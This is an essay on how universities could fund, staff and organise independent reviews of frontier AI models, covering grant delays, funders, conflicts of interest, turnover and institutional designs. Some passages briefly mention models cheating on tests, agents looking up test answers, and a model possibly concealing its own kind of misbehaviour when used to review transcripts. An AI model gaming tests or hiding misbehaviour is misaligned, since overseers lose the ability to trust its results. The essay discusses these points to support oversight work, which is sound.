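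In fiscal 2025, NSF evaluated 43,532 proposals and funded 8,377 of them, or 19%, down from 26% the year before. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, the number of new grants fell by about 20% while NSF's total funding held steady, a sign that more of the money is going to fewer, larger projects. The number of proposals also rose, from about 40,000 in fiscal 2024. Had it stayed at that level, the same number of awards in 2025 would have meant a success rate of 21%.

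The number of awards kept falling in 2026. Agarwal reports that NSF's computing directorate had made 474 awards by July 5, compared with an average of 838 by the same point in fiscal years 2021 to 2024. In September, Zhang (2026) reported that NSF as a whole had so far issued over 40% fewer research grants than in recent years.

When the success rate falls, even the groups that win grants spend more time writing proposals. NSF research grants usually last about three years, so a group that relies on three overlapping grants has to win one a year. It has to write about four proposals a year on average at a success rate of 26%, and more than five at 19%. If each proposal takes the professor four weeks, she now spends 21 weeks a year on proposals instead of 15. Universities recover some of the cost of administering research from the grants they win, but this money doesn't pay for the work on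 failed proposals.

### How far the models move in the meantime

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that no model since has led for as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

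The table applies that figure to a grant. The decision time is NSF's target, and the other lengths are guesses, probably optimistic for a group that has to recruit.

| Stage | Length | Weeks since the idea | Changes of lead by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and submitting | 8 weeks | 8 | 1 |
| NSF's decision | 26 weeks | 34 | 5 |
| Setting up the award and hiring | 13 weeks | 47 | 7 |
| Building and running the test | 13 weeks | 60 | 9 |

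The lead changes three or four times during NSF's decision alone. With a wait of 395 days, it would change eight times.

Claude Opus 4.6 was released on February 5, 2026. A professor who applied that day for a grant to test it could have expected a decision in early August. By then, METR had published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. If hiring took another 13 weeks, her new researcher would have started in early November, about six weeks after METR published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

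The arrival of a new leading model is only a rough measure of how quickly a result goes out of date. The new model may be barely ahead, and customers may keep using the old one for a year. A late finding that Opus 4.6 gives dangerous medical advice could still protect some of those customers.

### What slow money rules out

Because a grant decision takes six months, a group that needs a new grant can't review a particular model in time to inform its release. The group would also find it hard to use the first weeks after a release, even for an open-weight model. No plausible reform would fix this. If NSF halved its decision time, the group in the table would still need 47 weeks to get a result.

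Slow grant funding does much less harm to work on methods. A way to detect that an agent has looked up test answers, or to estimate how often a deception probe misses, can outlast many models. Princeton's leaderboard, for example, didn't require a new idea for each model added to it.

Grants can also pay for repeated testing if the proposal describes a procedure instead of naming a model. A group could promise to test the two most capable models available to it on the first day of each quarter, and explain how it will choose them. NSF generally lets researchers change their methods without asking, but requires approval for changes to a project's objectives or scope. Under such a proposal, switching to a new model wouldn't change the objectives or scope. Reviewers may object that the group can't say exactly what it will test, but the field's history gives them good reason to accept this.

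Reviews with a fixed date are even easier to plan. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI instead of waiting for a release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for finding misalignment risks than assessments of one model at its release. A university group can include a review scheduled for next June in a grant proposal, although it would still need the companies to give it access.

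The budget is the harder problem, because a group fixes it in the proposal. Monmouth University, citing NSF's financial report for fiscal 2025, puts the average award at $260,362. This is probably a yearly amount, because 8,377 awards of that size would total only $2.2 billion, a quarter of NSF's budget that year.

Suppose the group budgets $15,000 a year for one test of an agent, which is what the test costs on the best model when the group writes its proposal. By Gundlach and colleagues' lowest estimate, the cost of running the best available model triples each year. If that continues, and the first test takes place a year after the proposal, the three annual tests will cost $45,000, $135,000 and $405,000. The last would cost more than an average NSF award pays in a year, and the group would have to get free credits or cut the number of runs.

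A group with a working harness and trained staff doesn't need a new grant for each model, so it avoids most of the delay in the table. But it cannot easily survive a gap between grants. In one case Agarwal describes, NSF told a researcher that it would fund two pending proposals in spring 2025. The grants never came, and the researcher had to let go of a senior postdoc and a full-time research employee. Universities often cover such gaps with bridge funding, a short-term subsidy from their own reserves, but many of the association's members say this money is running out. A reviewing group that lays off an employee may lose the only person who knows how its harness works.

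### Faster and more flexible grants

The UK's AISI runs the best-documented alternative, the Alignment Project, which offered up to £1 million per project for research on making AI systems act as people intend. AISI's *How to apply* lists a first-round deadline of September 10, 2025, with first-stage results due only a week later. Shortlisted applicants then wrote a full proposal with help from AISI's team.

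AISI says it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. It shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60. Under 8% of applications succeeded, a much lower rate than at NSF, but most unsuccessful applicants had written only a short first application. The UK government announced the awards in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* on February 20, 2026, more than five months after the deadline, so the winners waited nearly as long as they would have at NSF.

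The government promised a second round at the same time. AISI has since written that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A professor can't hire a permanent engineer on the basis of a programme that may not be repeated. The project also funds work on reducing the danger from misaligned systems, so a proposal to run existing tests on each new model would probably not fit.

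AISI's other scheme is smaller. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, reports 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, with larger awards planned for later rounds. The projects study what happens when hospitals, power grids and other critical systems come to rely on AI, so they are even further from testing a particular model.

Arena, a company that ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer, funds work that is closer to reviewing. Its *Supporting Independent Research in AI Evaluation* describes grants of up to $50,000 per project for tenure-track faculty at American institutions. Arena says it typically replies within eight weeks of a deadline. The researchers work independently by default, and Arena encourages them to publish. Arena (2026) announced its first seven projects that spring. One asks whether developers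 can cheaply train a model to do well on Arena's own rankings, and another studies how well models monitor their own reasoning. None of the project titles names a model, so the research should stay relevant even after the leading model has changed several times.

Arena decides in eight weeks, compared with six months at NSF. But Arena has gone from quarterly deadlines to two calls a year, so a professor who has an idea just after one call closes may wait six months for the next and two more for an answer, which is longer than NSF's average decision time. The grant is also small: it would have covered the model usage behind Princeton's leaderboard, but it won't employ a postdoctoral researcher for a year.

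Developers and philanthropists have sometimes moved faster. In December 2023, OpenAI and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt offered $10 million in "Superalignment Fast Grants" of $100,000 to $2 million, and OpenAI aimed to answer applicants within four weeks of the deadline. By the summer of 2024, OpenAI's Superalignment team no longer existed. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research. Applicants first submitted only 300 words, and the foundation aimed to reply within two weeks. Short first applications like these save researchers a great deal of unpaid work, however long the final decision takes.

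In March 2026, the US Department of Energy opened a $293 million call for AI research in science, with a first deadline about six weeks later. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* warns that such calls favour institutions that already have a team, partners and administrators. A poorer university could miss the deadline while still looking for a partner.

These programmes pay for research projects, some of which will produce better tests. None was set up mainly to keep a reviewing team employed. Even if a grant arrives in a month, the group has to look for money again when the project ends, so a regular income would increase reviewing capacity more than faster decisions would.

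### How the specialist evaluators pay for their work

Some of the universities' competitors have regular income. METR reported in its August 2026 "Funding update" that it had raised roughly $71 million in commitments over six months. It listed only broad purposes for the money, such as assessing risks, evaluating monitoring systems and investigating incidents. METR can therefore decide next spring which model or company to examine, which a professor with a grant for one defined project often can't do.

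If the average NSF award of $260,362 is a yearly figure, the money would pay for about 90 three-year awards of that size. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees.

CNBC (2026) compares the $71 million with METR's total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. This probably exaggerates the growth, because donors can spread a commitment over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced approximately $17 million from a group of philanthropists, more than METR's total contributions that year, so some of it evidently counted towards other years. METR has certainly become much richer, but its yearly income may not have grown fivefold.

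Other specialists have also received flexible funding. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. General support lets an organisation pay its staff and change its plans. A foundation could fund a university group on similar terms, but it might reasonably prefer METR, which has no teaching timetable and already works with the largest developers.

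METR's main problem is now hiring rather than money. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite having raised substantial funds. Another million dollars for METR may therefore produce no extra reviews for some time. The same million could keep several trained people in a university group that would otherwise have to dismiss them. A donor who wants more reviews should probably consider those groups first, as long as they have models to test.

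### Whether company money compromises academics

Developers have far more money than NSF, but academics who take it might go easy on them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that true independence depends on more than who pays. An auditor also has to consider whether an unfavourable report will lose it future business. Freedman of Fathom worries that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large laboratories for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

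Many academics already have such ties. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla studied computer science faculty at four leading North American universities and reported in 2021 that more than half of the AI researchers whose funding they could determine had received money from large technology companies. The share could be quite different today, or at universities that are less rich and well connected.

The study measures how common the funding is, not how it affects results. There is better evidence on that from medicine, where a 2017 Cochrane review found that drug and device studies reached favourable conclusions more often when the manufacturer had sponsored them. The closest parallel is a developer paying academics to test its own model. A grant to study statistics or a gift of API credits is less similar, because the company has less at stake in any one result. But a professor who hopes for a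 second grant still has a reason to soften her criticism, and may do so without noticing.

Arena has a commercial interest in people trusting its rankings, but one of its grants pays two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University to find out whether developers can game them. Under its earlier name, LMArena (2026) disclosed that it sells evaluations to AI companies, and that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to improve their models. Arena's decision to fund this project is a good sign, though it would be a better sign if Arena published results that embarrassed it.

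The usual reply to the objection is that several donors should pay into a fund and let an independent body choose who gets the grants. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, or 21%, and AISI put the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. If a grantee published something damaging about OpenAI, the company couldn't easily punish that group by cutting off its grant. It could refuse to contribute to the next round, which at the average award of £450,000 would mean about twelve fewer projects. But that loss would fall on the whole field instead of one research group, so no single professor would have much reason to withhold criticism.

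How well a pooled fund protects researchers from its donors also depends on who runs it. The AI Safety Fund began in 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. The Frontier Model Forum, which the four companies had founded, later took over running it from an outside institute. Pooling still protects researchers from any one company in such a fund, but much less from all the companies together. The companies might well all prefer, for example, to pay for new methods rather than for outsiders to check their release decisions.

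Blind funding goes further by hiding the donor from the recipient, or the recipient from the donor, until the work is finished. This secrecy would be hard to maintain in a field this small, where grantees announce their awards and a developer can see who is sending thousands of strange prompts to its model. A compulsory levy on developers would do more, because no company could threaten to leave the pool. Anthropic seems to want something in this direction. It pays Accenture directly for now, but CNBC quotes its view that money for evaluators should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

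METR has a simpler rule. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers, but it does accept free model usage, which would be expensive to replace. A whole university could hardly adopt this rule, because an AI company may also be funding other parts of the university, such as a chemistry building. A reviewing group could adopt it for its own staff and publicly list any free credits, so that readers would know when the company under review had paid for the tests.

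## Students and staff leaving for industry

Even with steady funding, a group has to keep its staff, and the usual objection is that companies hire them away. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), for example, repeats the claim that 70% of new doctorates go straight into industry. More recent figures are less discouraging, at least for professors. Universities have more trouble keeping junior researchers, and they employ very few of the engineers that a reviewing group needs.

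### Where new doctorates go

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada by the sector of their first job. The count includes only those who entered one of three sectors.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2014 | 85 | 43 | 8 | 63% |
| 2018 | 162 | 73 | 3 | 68% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
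| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

Industry's share peaked in 2022. Over the next two years the number of people taking academic jobs almost doubled, while the number going to industry barely changed. By 2024 industry's share was only slightly higher than in 2014, and both sectors were hiring more than three times as many people as they had then.

Stanford HAI says this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. That may be too optimistic, because these are first jobs, and a first academic job is often a two- or three-year postdoc. The recovery may also be over. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, part of its annual Taulbee Survey of North American departments, covers all computing doctorates, not just those in AI. In the 63 departments that reported every year, industry's share of American doctorates fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to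 61.4% in 2025. Across all departments, 488 people with new American doctorates took academic jobs in 2025, although the survey lacks employment data for more than a quarter of that year's graduates.

Few of those 488 will work on testing AI models. But all 488 could fill 61 groups of eight, so a shortage of young researchers is not what stops universities from reviewing models.

### How many professors leave

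Few of the professors who leave their departments go to companies. According to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, departments lost 267 faculty members in 2025. Of these, 105 retired, 101 moved to another academic job and 20 (7.5%) took a job outside academia. Departments also hired 55 people from industry that year, mostly into teaching and other posts that don't lead to tenure.

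Universities still had trouble filling posts. They filled 78% of the assistant professorships they tried to fill. When a search for any kind of post failed, the most common reason was that candidates had turned down the offer. The survey doesn't record which candidates went to companies and which preferred another university.

The 2025 figures also predate a wave of departures in 2026. TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026) reports that The Atlantic counted more than 80 current and former professors at four AI companies, and that observers think this count is too low. Some of them are philosophers, economists and physicists. Even if all 80 had been computer scientists in North America, they would be about 2% of the 4,220 tenure-track computing faculty there.

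An average like this is little help in understanding reviewing, which depends on a small number of people. In *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张 lists Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois among the professors who joined Meta in July 2026. Both had worked on DecodingTrust, a 2023 academic evaluation that tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for toxic answers, privacy leaks and other faults. When such a professor leaves, the university may also lose their grants, their contacts at developers and the reason students had for joining the group.

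Some professors go on leave instead of resigning, so a survey of departures may miss them at first. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there. Older data also suggest that moves to industry tend to last. Economists followed about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021 for a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) reports that researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave universities as older ones, and that about 70% of those who moved were still at a company five years later.

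### What the jobs pay

The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries* gives median American pay for nine months of work in 2025:

| University post | Median pay |
|---|---|
| Postdoctoral researcher | $66,504 |
| Researcher outside the tenure track | $126,250 |
| Assistant professor | $131,032 |
| Full professor | $203,943 |

Developers pay much more than universities. In 2025, Anthropic advertised jobs for research engineers at more than $300,000 a year, not counting any shares. Evaluators also pay junior staff more than universities do, so a postdoc who wants to review models can get a large pay rise without joining a developer. The UK's AISI advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000, and METR has advertised some at well over $200,000.

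The most quoted pay gap is between the top 1% of AI researchers in industry and their counterparts in universities. Between 2001 and 2021, yearly income in constant prices rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million for the industry group and from $301,000 to $392,000 for the university group. The typical gain from moving is smaller. Researchers who left for industry earned 63% more on average than similar people who moved between universities, according to 이's *연구실서 빅테크로… 기업에 쏠리는 AI 인재·연산자원*, which describes the same study. These data stop in 2021, before the recent bidding for AI researchers, so the typical gain is probably larger now.

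Companies attract students and staff with resources as well as pay. When Anca Dragan of Berkeley joined Google DeepMind, she said she needed the data, computing and budget that frontier safety research requires. Gonzalez said someone with a company's resources would find it very hard to go back to working with graduate students who have little equipment. Reviewers have another reason to leave, because a developer's employees can examine models that outsiders may never see. Raising university salaries would keep some people, but not those who mainly want better access.

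### Why turnover harms reviewing

Losing staff is a bigger problem for a reviewing group than for an ordinary research project, because a reviewing group has to run the same test on next year's model and compare the scores. In an ordinary project, a doctoral student can write the code for a paper, publish the results and leave, and the paper is still useful even if nobody runs the code again.

Comparing successive models' scores depends on details that people often don't write down. Suppose a student's test harness let a model try three times to load a web page before it counted the task as failed. After she graduates, her successor rewrites that code to allow only one try. The next model scores lower, and the group reports a decline in ability that never happened. Someone who had worked on both versions would probably have noticed the change.

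The software also needs maintenance between reviews. Developers change their APIs and retire old models, and websites used in tests change their layout, so a harness that worked in March may fail in September. Repairing it doesn't lead to a paper, so a student has little reason to do it. But if the group spends the first two days of a three-day testing window on repairs, it has only one day left for testing.

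New staff also take time to become useful. A developer or government may require a security check before they see confidential material. They then have to learn how earlier models behaved, including the ways those models cheated on tests.

Suppose each newcomer needs six months of training before contributing to a review. If everyone in the hypothetical group of eight stays for two years, four people leave each year. Training their replacements takes 24 of the group's 96 person-months, leaving enough staff time for three reviews instead of four. If people stay for six years, training takes only eight person-months a year. Longer contracts would therefore recover most of the staff time needed for the fourth review without extra posts.

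### The missing research engineer

Research engineers are well suited to keeping the software working, because they are programmers who build and maintain tools for researchers and don't have to finish a thesis or compete for a professorship. University departments have few such posts. Of 110 departments that gave the Computing Research Association their hiring plans, only 28 reported researchers outside the tenure track. Those 28 had 195 such researchers and expected to have 196 a year later, while the 110 departments had 3,571 assistant, associate and full professors. The count is only a rough measure of research engineers, since it includes scientists who do their own research and may leave out engineers whom universities classify as support staff.

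Some universities have created posts for research software engineers. University College London set up a central group of them in 2012, and Princeton did something similar a few years later. The university employs the engineers, and departments or research projects pay for some of their time. When a project ends, its engineer can move to another and still help the first group if needed. In 2022, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's philanthropy began funding software engineering centres at Cambridge, Georgia Tech, Johns Hopkins and the University of Washington. The closest example to reviewing is Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which has employed research engineers to maintain its HELM tests.

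A central engineering group suits reviewing because two of its engineers can learn the same harness, so the work doesn't depend on one person. But the group has other clients, and its engineers may be busy in the week a developer offers access. A reviewing group would need a written agreement that it can call on them at short notice.

A well-funded group could afford a researcher at the median salary, which is about $168,000 for a full year. Adding 30% for benefits brings the cost to about $219,000, or 84% of the average NSF award if the award figure is yearly. A professor with one grant can't afford that, but several professors could share the cost. This will be harder at poorer institutions. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that in states that have historically won little federal research money, the median R1 university spent $6.1 million on computing research in fiscal 2024,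 compared with $14.9 million at R1 universities elsewhere.

The engineer who maintains a group's evaluation harness needs a path to promotion. If her university promotes people only for papers, she will either write papers instead of maintaining the harness or leave for a company that rewards that work.

### Reviewing a future employer

Students and staff who hope to work for a developer may review its models less critically. A student who reviews Anthropic's tests in March may apply for a job at Anthropic in September. Professors with permanent posts have less at stake, but they may not want to annoy a company that hires their students.

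Researchers who hope for industry jobs might plausibly review companies' models less critically, though most people who raise this concern offer little evidence. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that some observers worry that corporate backing distorts how researchers work. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that industry's dominance has already influenced what AI safety researchers study. Neither concern is quite about job prospects, which could lead a researcher to soften a review to please a company that has never paid her.

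Economists have studied this problem in other professions. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia compared credit analysts' ratings of companies with those from other agencies. They reported in 2016 that analysts who went on to work for a company they had rated had inflated its rating before they left, but not the ratings of other companies. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them.

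Job prospects can also make people stricter. Ed deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces American financial law, and reported in 2015 that those who later joined private law firms had generally been more aggressive in court. A lawyer who wins hard cases shows future employers how good she is. But the team also found signs of leniency among some lawyers, so the effect probably depends on what the next employer wants.

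AI developers may want outside reviewers to be tough in some tasks and lenient in others. A company that needs people to attack its models has good reason to hire the student who broke its last one, and a student who knows this will try hard when she tests a model. Her incentives are worse when she reviews a safety argument, because the company gains little from an outsider who tells regulators that the argument is weak. Reviewing an argument also depends on judgment, which leaves more room for leniency than a fixed test with a scoring rule. Methodology reviewers have a lot of discretion, as patent examiners and credit analysts do.

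A group can reduce its reviewers' discretion by writing down before it starts which tests it will run and what result would count as a failure. It could also exclude anyone applying for a job at a developer from reviews of that developer. Employees of METR and AISI can apply for jobs at developers too, but students are more exposed to this conflict of interest because nearly all of them have to look for a job soon.

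### Training people who review elsewhere

Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that as companies draw professors and students away, society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. That is a good argument about people who join developers, but those who leave universities for METR or AISI are still outside reviewers, with better access than they had before.

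A university might add more reviewing capacity by training people than by testing models. Suppose the group of eight trains one person a year who joins an evaluator and stays for four years. After four years, the evaluator has four extra people, who supply 48 person-months a year, enough for two reviews. The group can do only one, because it has only one access agreement. This works only if the evaluator has models to test and lacks staff, which seems to be true of METR, and only if the graduates wouldn't have joined it anyway.

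The published figures don't show how often evaluators leave academia for industry, because neither Stanford HAI nor the Computing Research Association counts evaluators separately. Government hired only nine of the 442 new AI PhD graduates in Stanford HAI's 2024 count, and few of those nine are likely to be testing frontier models. The US government can't easily hire many more, because federal agencies mostly hire citizens and 55% of people who earned US doctorates in software-related AI fields in 2024 were not US residents.

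Not all well-known evaluators come from universities. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, came from a doctoral programme in machine learning at the University of Tübingen, but Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Some people belong to a university and an outside organisation at the same time, including researchers on the persuasion study who were at both Oxford and AISI.

Universities could also hire people with master's degrees for this work. American universities awarded about 95,000 master's degrees in software-related AI fields in 2024, compared with about 6,000 doctorates, though this broad category includes ordinary programming. Someone with a master's degree can maintain a harness or read agents' logs, and the degree takes two years instead of the five or six for a doctorate.

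Teaching can't fully replace testing, because students learn to review models by doing it. A course can explain why a test harness might leak answers, but a student who has had to throw out her own results because of a leak will look for leaks in a developer's tests too. Even if a group's reviews come too late to influence a release, the people who worked on them may be able to finish the next ones in time.

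### AI agents as staff

AI agents can already do some of the work that universities lack people to do. In Princeton's shadow evaluation, they were capable engineers but had poor research judgment. This suits universities, which have plenty of expert judgment but few engineers. An agent could update a harness when an API changes or explain a former member's code to a newcomer, though it couldn't recover a decision that nobody recorded.

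Agents are less reliable at interpreting evidence. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in at first had only two days on site. They gave agents much of the analysis but rated their judgment well below that of human researchers. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Using agents was still reasonable, because the team would otherwise have had to leave most of the material unread. But a reviewer has to treat such output as leads and check anything important against the original records.

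How much labour agents save depends on how long people take to check their work. Suppose 14 of the 24 person-months in a review are engineering and agents do half of it. If checking takes three person-months, the review takes 20, and the group of eight can do 4.8 reviews a year instead of four. If checking takes seven person-months, the agents save nothing. The saving will probably be largest for code, which people can test by running it, and smallest for explanations of why a model misbehaved.

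Using an agent also creates a new dependence on developers. A group that uses Claude to examine Claude is relying on the product under review, and a model that tends to hide a certain kind of misbehaviour may also overlook it in the transcripts. An agent built on another company's model or an open-weight one would be safer, and comparing the findings of two agents would reveal some of their errors.

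Agents will probably improve faster than university salaries rise. If their judgment improves, their work will need less checking, but someone will still have to know when they are wrong. Students learn this partly by reading logs themselves, so a group that gives all its logs to agents will save time now but train fewer people who can supervise the agents.

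## Ways to organise university reviewing

A university can organise reviewing in at least five ways, and four of them move some of the work out of the ordinary research group of a professor and students. Academics are attractive as reviewers largely because they are free to publish and to displease a developer. Most of these four alternatives give up some of that freedom in return for staff, money or access.

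### Single projects and secondments

Most university reviews so far have been single projects. A professor picks a question, finds a grant and a student, tests a public model and publishes the result. This approach relieves none of the five shortages, but researchers can work around several of them by choosing cheap tests on public models. They also keep almost all of their independence and openness. The main weakness is turnover among students, so the group can't promise a review months in advance.

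In a secondment, the university lends an academic to a government institute or an evaluator, usually for a year or two. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets American federal agencies borrow university staff for up to two years, extendable to four. The agency and the university agree how to split the salary. In Britain, the task force that became AISI recruited Yarin Gal, an Oxford computer scientist, as its research director in 2023.

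A secondee can use the host's computing and its access to unreleased models. The hypothetical group of eight may test one unreleased model a year, which takes 24 of its 96 person-months. It could lend two people to AISI for a year and still finish its own review. If AISI had models to test but too few staff, the two secondees would use their 24 person-months to complete a second review, which the group could not have done at its university.

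If an academic worked on the second review while seconded to AISI, the review would belong to AISI. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* classes AISI as a "second party", between a developer's own testers and fully independent outsiders. The secondee keeps one advantage of being an academic. She has a job to go back to, so she can object to a decision more easily than a colleague whose career depends on AISI. Her university also gets back someone who has seen how pre-release testing works.

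### A pool of experts

A pool is a list of academics who have agreed in advance to review a developer's methods on request. The reviewers need documents and time but hardly any computing, and nobody has to maintain a harness. A pool therefore relieves the shortages of computing and engineers, and a small budget for fees replaces most of the grants, but developers still have to hand over the documents.

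The EU's AI Act provides for a pool of this kind, a scientific panel of independent experts, which the Commission limited to 60 members. The panel can alert the Commission to a systemic risk, and the Commission can appoint members to evaluate a model on its behalf. If 60 experts each gave ten days a year, and a methodology review took four people five days each, the panel could do 30 reviews a year. Conflicts of interest and clashing timetables would reduce that number, perhaps to 15, but that would still be a lot of reviewing for 600 days of work.

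Whoever chooses the experts has considerable influence over the result. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* also puts OpenAI's red-teaming network in the second-party category, and a pool of experts that a developer selects and pays would belong there. The American advisory group JASON limits its sponsors' influence by choosing its own members. Since 1960, a few dozen scientists, mostly academics, have spent part of each summer answering technical questions, many of them classified, for the US government. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, asked JASON to admit people DARPA had chosen, and withdrew its funding when JASON refused. Another Pentagon office took over the funding, but the Pentagon ended that contract in 2019, and JASON had to find another sponsor.

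A pool of academic reviewers for AI models would need several sponsors and control over its own membership. With both, it would keep much of what makes academics useful, since its members have permanent posts elsewhere and don't depend on the fees. It would lose openness when the documents are confidential. Its members would also work as individuals, so students would learn little from the reviews.

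### A standing centre

A standing centre has professional staff, secure premises and a budget that doesn't end with a project. Universities have run such centres for the US military for decades.

Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which the Department of Defense has sponsored since 1984, has around 700 staff. In 2015 the department renewed the institute's contract for up to $1.73 billion over ten years, or about $250,000 a year per staff member. Johns Hopkins' Applied Physics Laboratory has more than 8,000 staff and a budget of roughly $2 billion a year. It accounts for more than half of the university's research spending.

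A reviewing centre could be far smaller. A staff of twenty at the SEI's cost per head would cost about $5 million a year and could complete ten reviews a year, at 24 person-months each. METR's recent $71 million in commitments would fund such a centre for 14 years. A $6 million award that Carnegie Mellon received in 2024 for a joint centre on AI measurement with the National Institute of Standards and Technology would fund it for just over a year. The reviewing centre would also need an access agreement for each review, except those of open-weight models.

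Secure premises and a clear rule on conflicts of interest both make those agreements easier to get. The SEI is a federally funded research and development centre, a legal status that allows it to see sensitive and proprietary data that ordinary contractors can't. In return, such centres must stay free of conflicts of interest and may not compete with private companies for ordinary federal contracts. A developer might show its training methods to a centre that has promised never to build or sell a rival model, although the centre's employees could still leave for a competitor.

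The SEI's record on openness is mixed. Its CERT Coordination Center, which dates from 1988, collects reports of software flaws and normally publishes them after 45 days, whether or not the vendor has a fix. That is a better rule than most AI reviewers have. But in 2014 two SEI researchers withdrew a conference talk on unmasking users of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, because the institute hadn't approved the material for release. A federal judge confirmed in 2016 that the Defense Department had funded the research and that investigators had obtained results from it by subpoena. A sponsor or a court can use research in ways the researchers didn't choose, and a centre with one dominant sponsor is less able to object.

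Most staff at these laboratories don't teach or have tenure. A centre would solve the shortage of engineers by giving them a career that doesn't depend on papers, but its staff would lack the job security that lets a professor speak freely. The centre could restore some of that freedom by giving a tenured professor control over publication and by adopting a fixed deadline like CERT's.

### A separate organisation

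Academics can also leave their university to set up their own organisation. MITRE, a nonprofit that now runs several research centres for the US government, began this way in 1958. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had designed an air-defence system, but MIT didn't want the long job of integrating it, so some of the laboratory's staff moved to the new organisation. Like that job, much of reviewing is skilled, repetitive work with little research value.

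The closest AI examples are Transluce, whose leader is from Berkeley, and Arena, which grew out of a Berkeley student project. Such an organisation can pay market salaries, sign a confidentiality agreement in days and raise money for general purposes. This eases the shortages of staff and flexible funding, and removes the need to publish novel papers. The organisation still has to buy its computing and negotiate access like everyone else.

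What a research group loses by leaving its university depends on how it is funded. Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. A nonprofit with broad philanthropic support has more freedom, but it has no permanent posts and may have to close if developers stop giving it access to their models. Neither has the full independence that made professors attractive as reviewers, though both may be excellent reviewers.

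| Arrangement | Shortages it relieves | Shortages it leaves | Cost in independence or openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single projects | None | All five, though work on public models avoids several | Very little |
| Secondment | Computing, access | Staff at the university, academic credit | The host chooses the task and controls publication |
| Pool of experts | Computing, engineers, most of the need for grants | Access to documents, academic credit | Depends on who picks the members; reports may be confidential |
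| Standing centre | Computing, staff, grants, and part of the access problem | The developer's consent | Reliance on a main sponsor; staff without tenure |
| Separate organisation | Staff, grants, pressure for novel papers | Access, computing | Reliance on donors or customers |

These arrangements work better together. A centre with ten engineers could maintain a harness for several ordinary groups, which would design the tests and publish the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends consortia and subcontracting where no single auditor has all the expertise, and calls for funding for public analysis of how good audits and auditors are. Ordinary university groups could do that analysis from published reports, without joining the audits.

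### Who counts as independent

Rules on independence will decide which of these arrangements can be used for confidential or official reviews. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 sets five minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. Under these conditions, developers should embed more than one organisation, protect evaluators from retaliation, and give them the same access as senior employees who do comparable work. Evaluators should also have full editorial control, subject to time-limited redactions for reasons such as security or privacy. Many professors signed the letter, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, but only in a personal capacity.

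A university would welcome the condition on editorial control, which is close to what its own contracts office would demand. The condition on independence is harder to meet. A university can easily accept that developers may not own or govern an evaluator or pay it according to its findings, but the evaluator also shouldn't have "other significant commercial business" with developers. California State University, for example, agreed in 2025 to pay OpenAI about $17 million for ChatGPT accounts across its campuses. That contract could count as significant business if the evaluator is the whole university, but probably wouldn't if it is a centre with its own budget.

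The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's voluntary standard, as an example of more detailed terms. METR, SecureBio and Transluce have already used it. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. The standard includes a checklist of specific conflicts.

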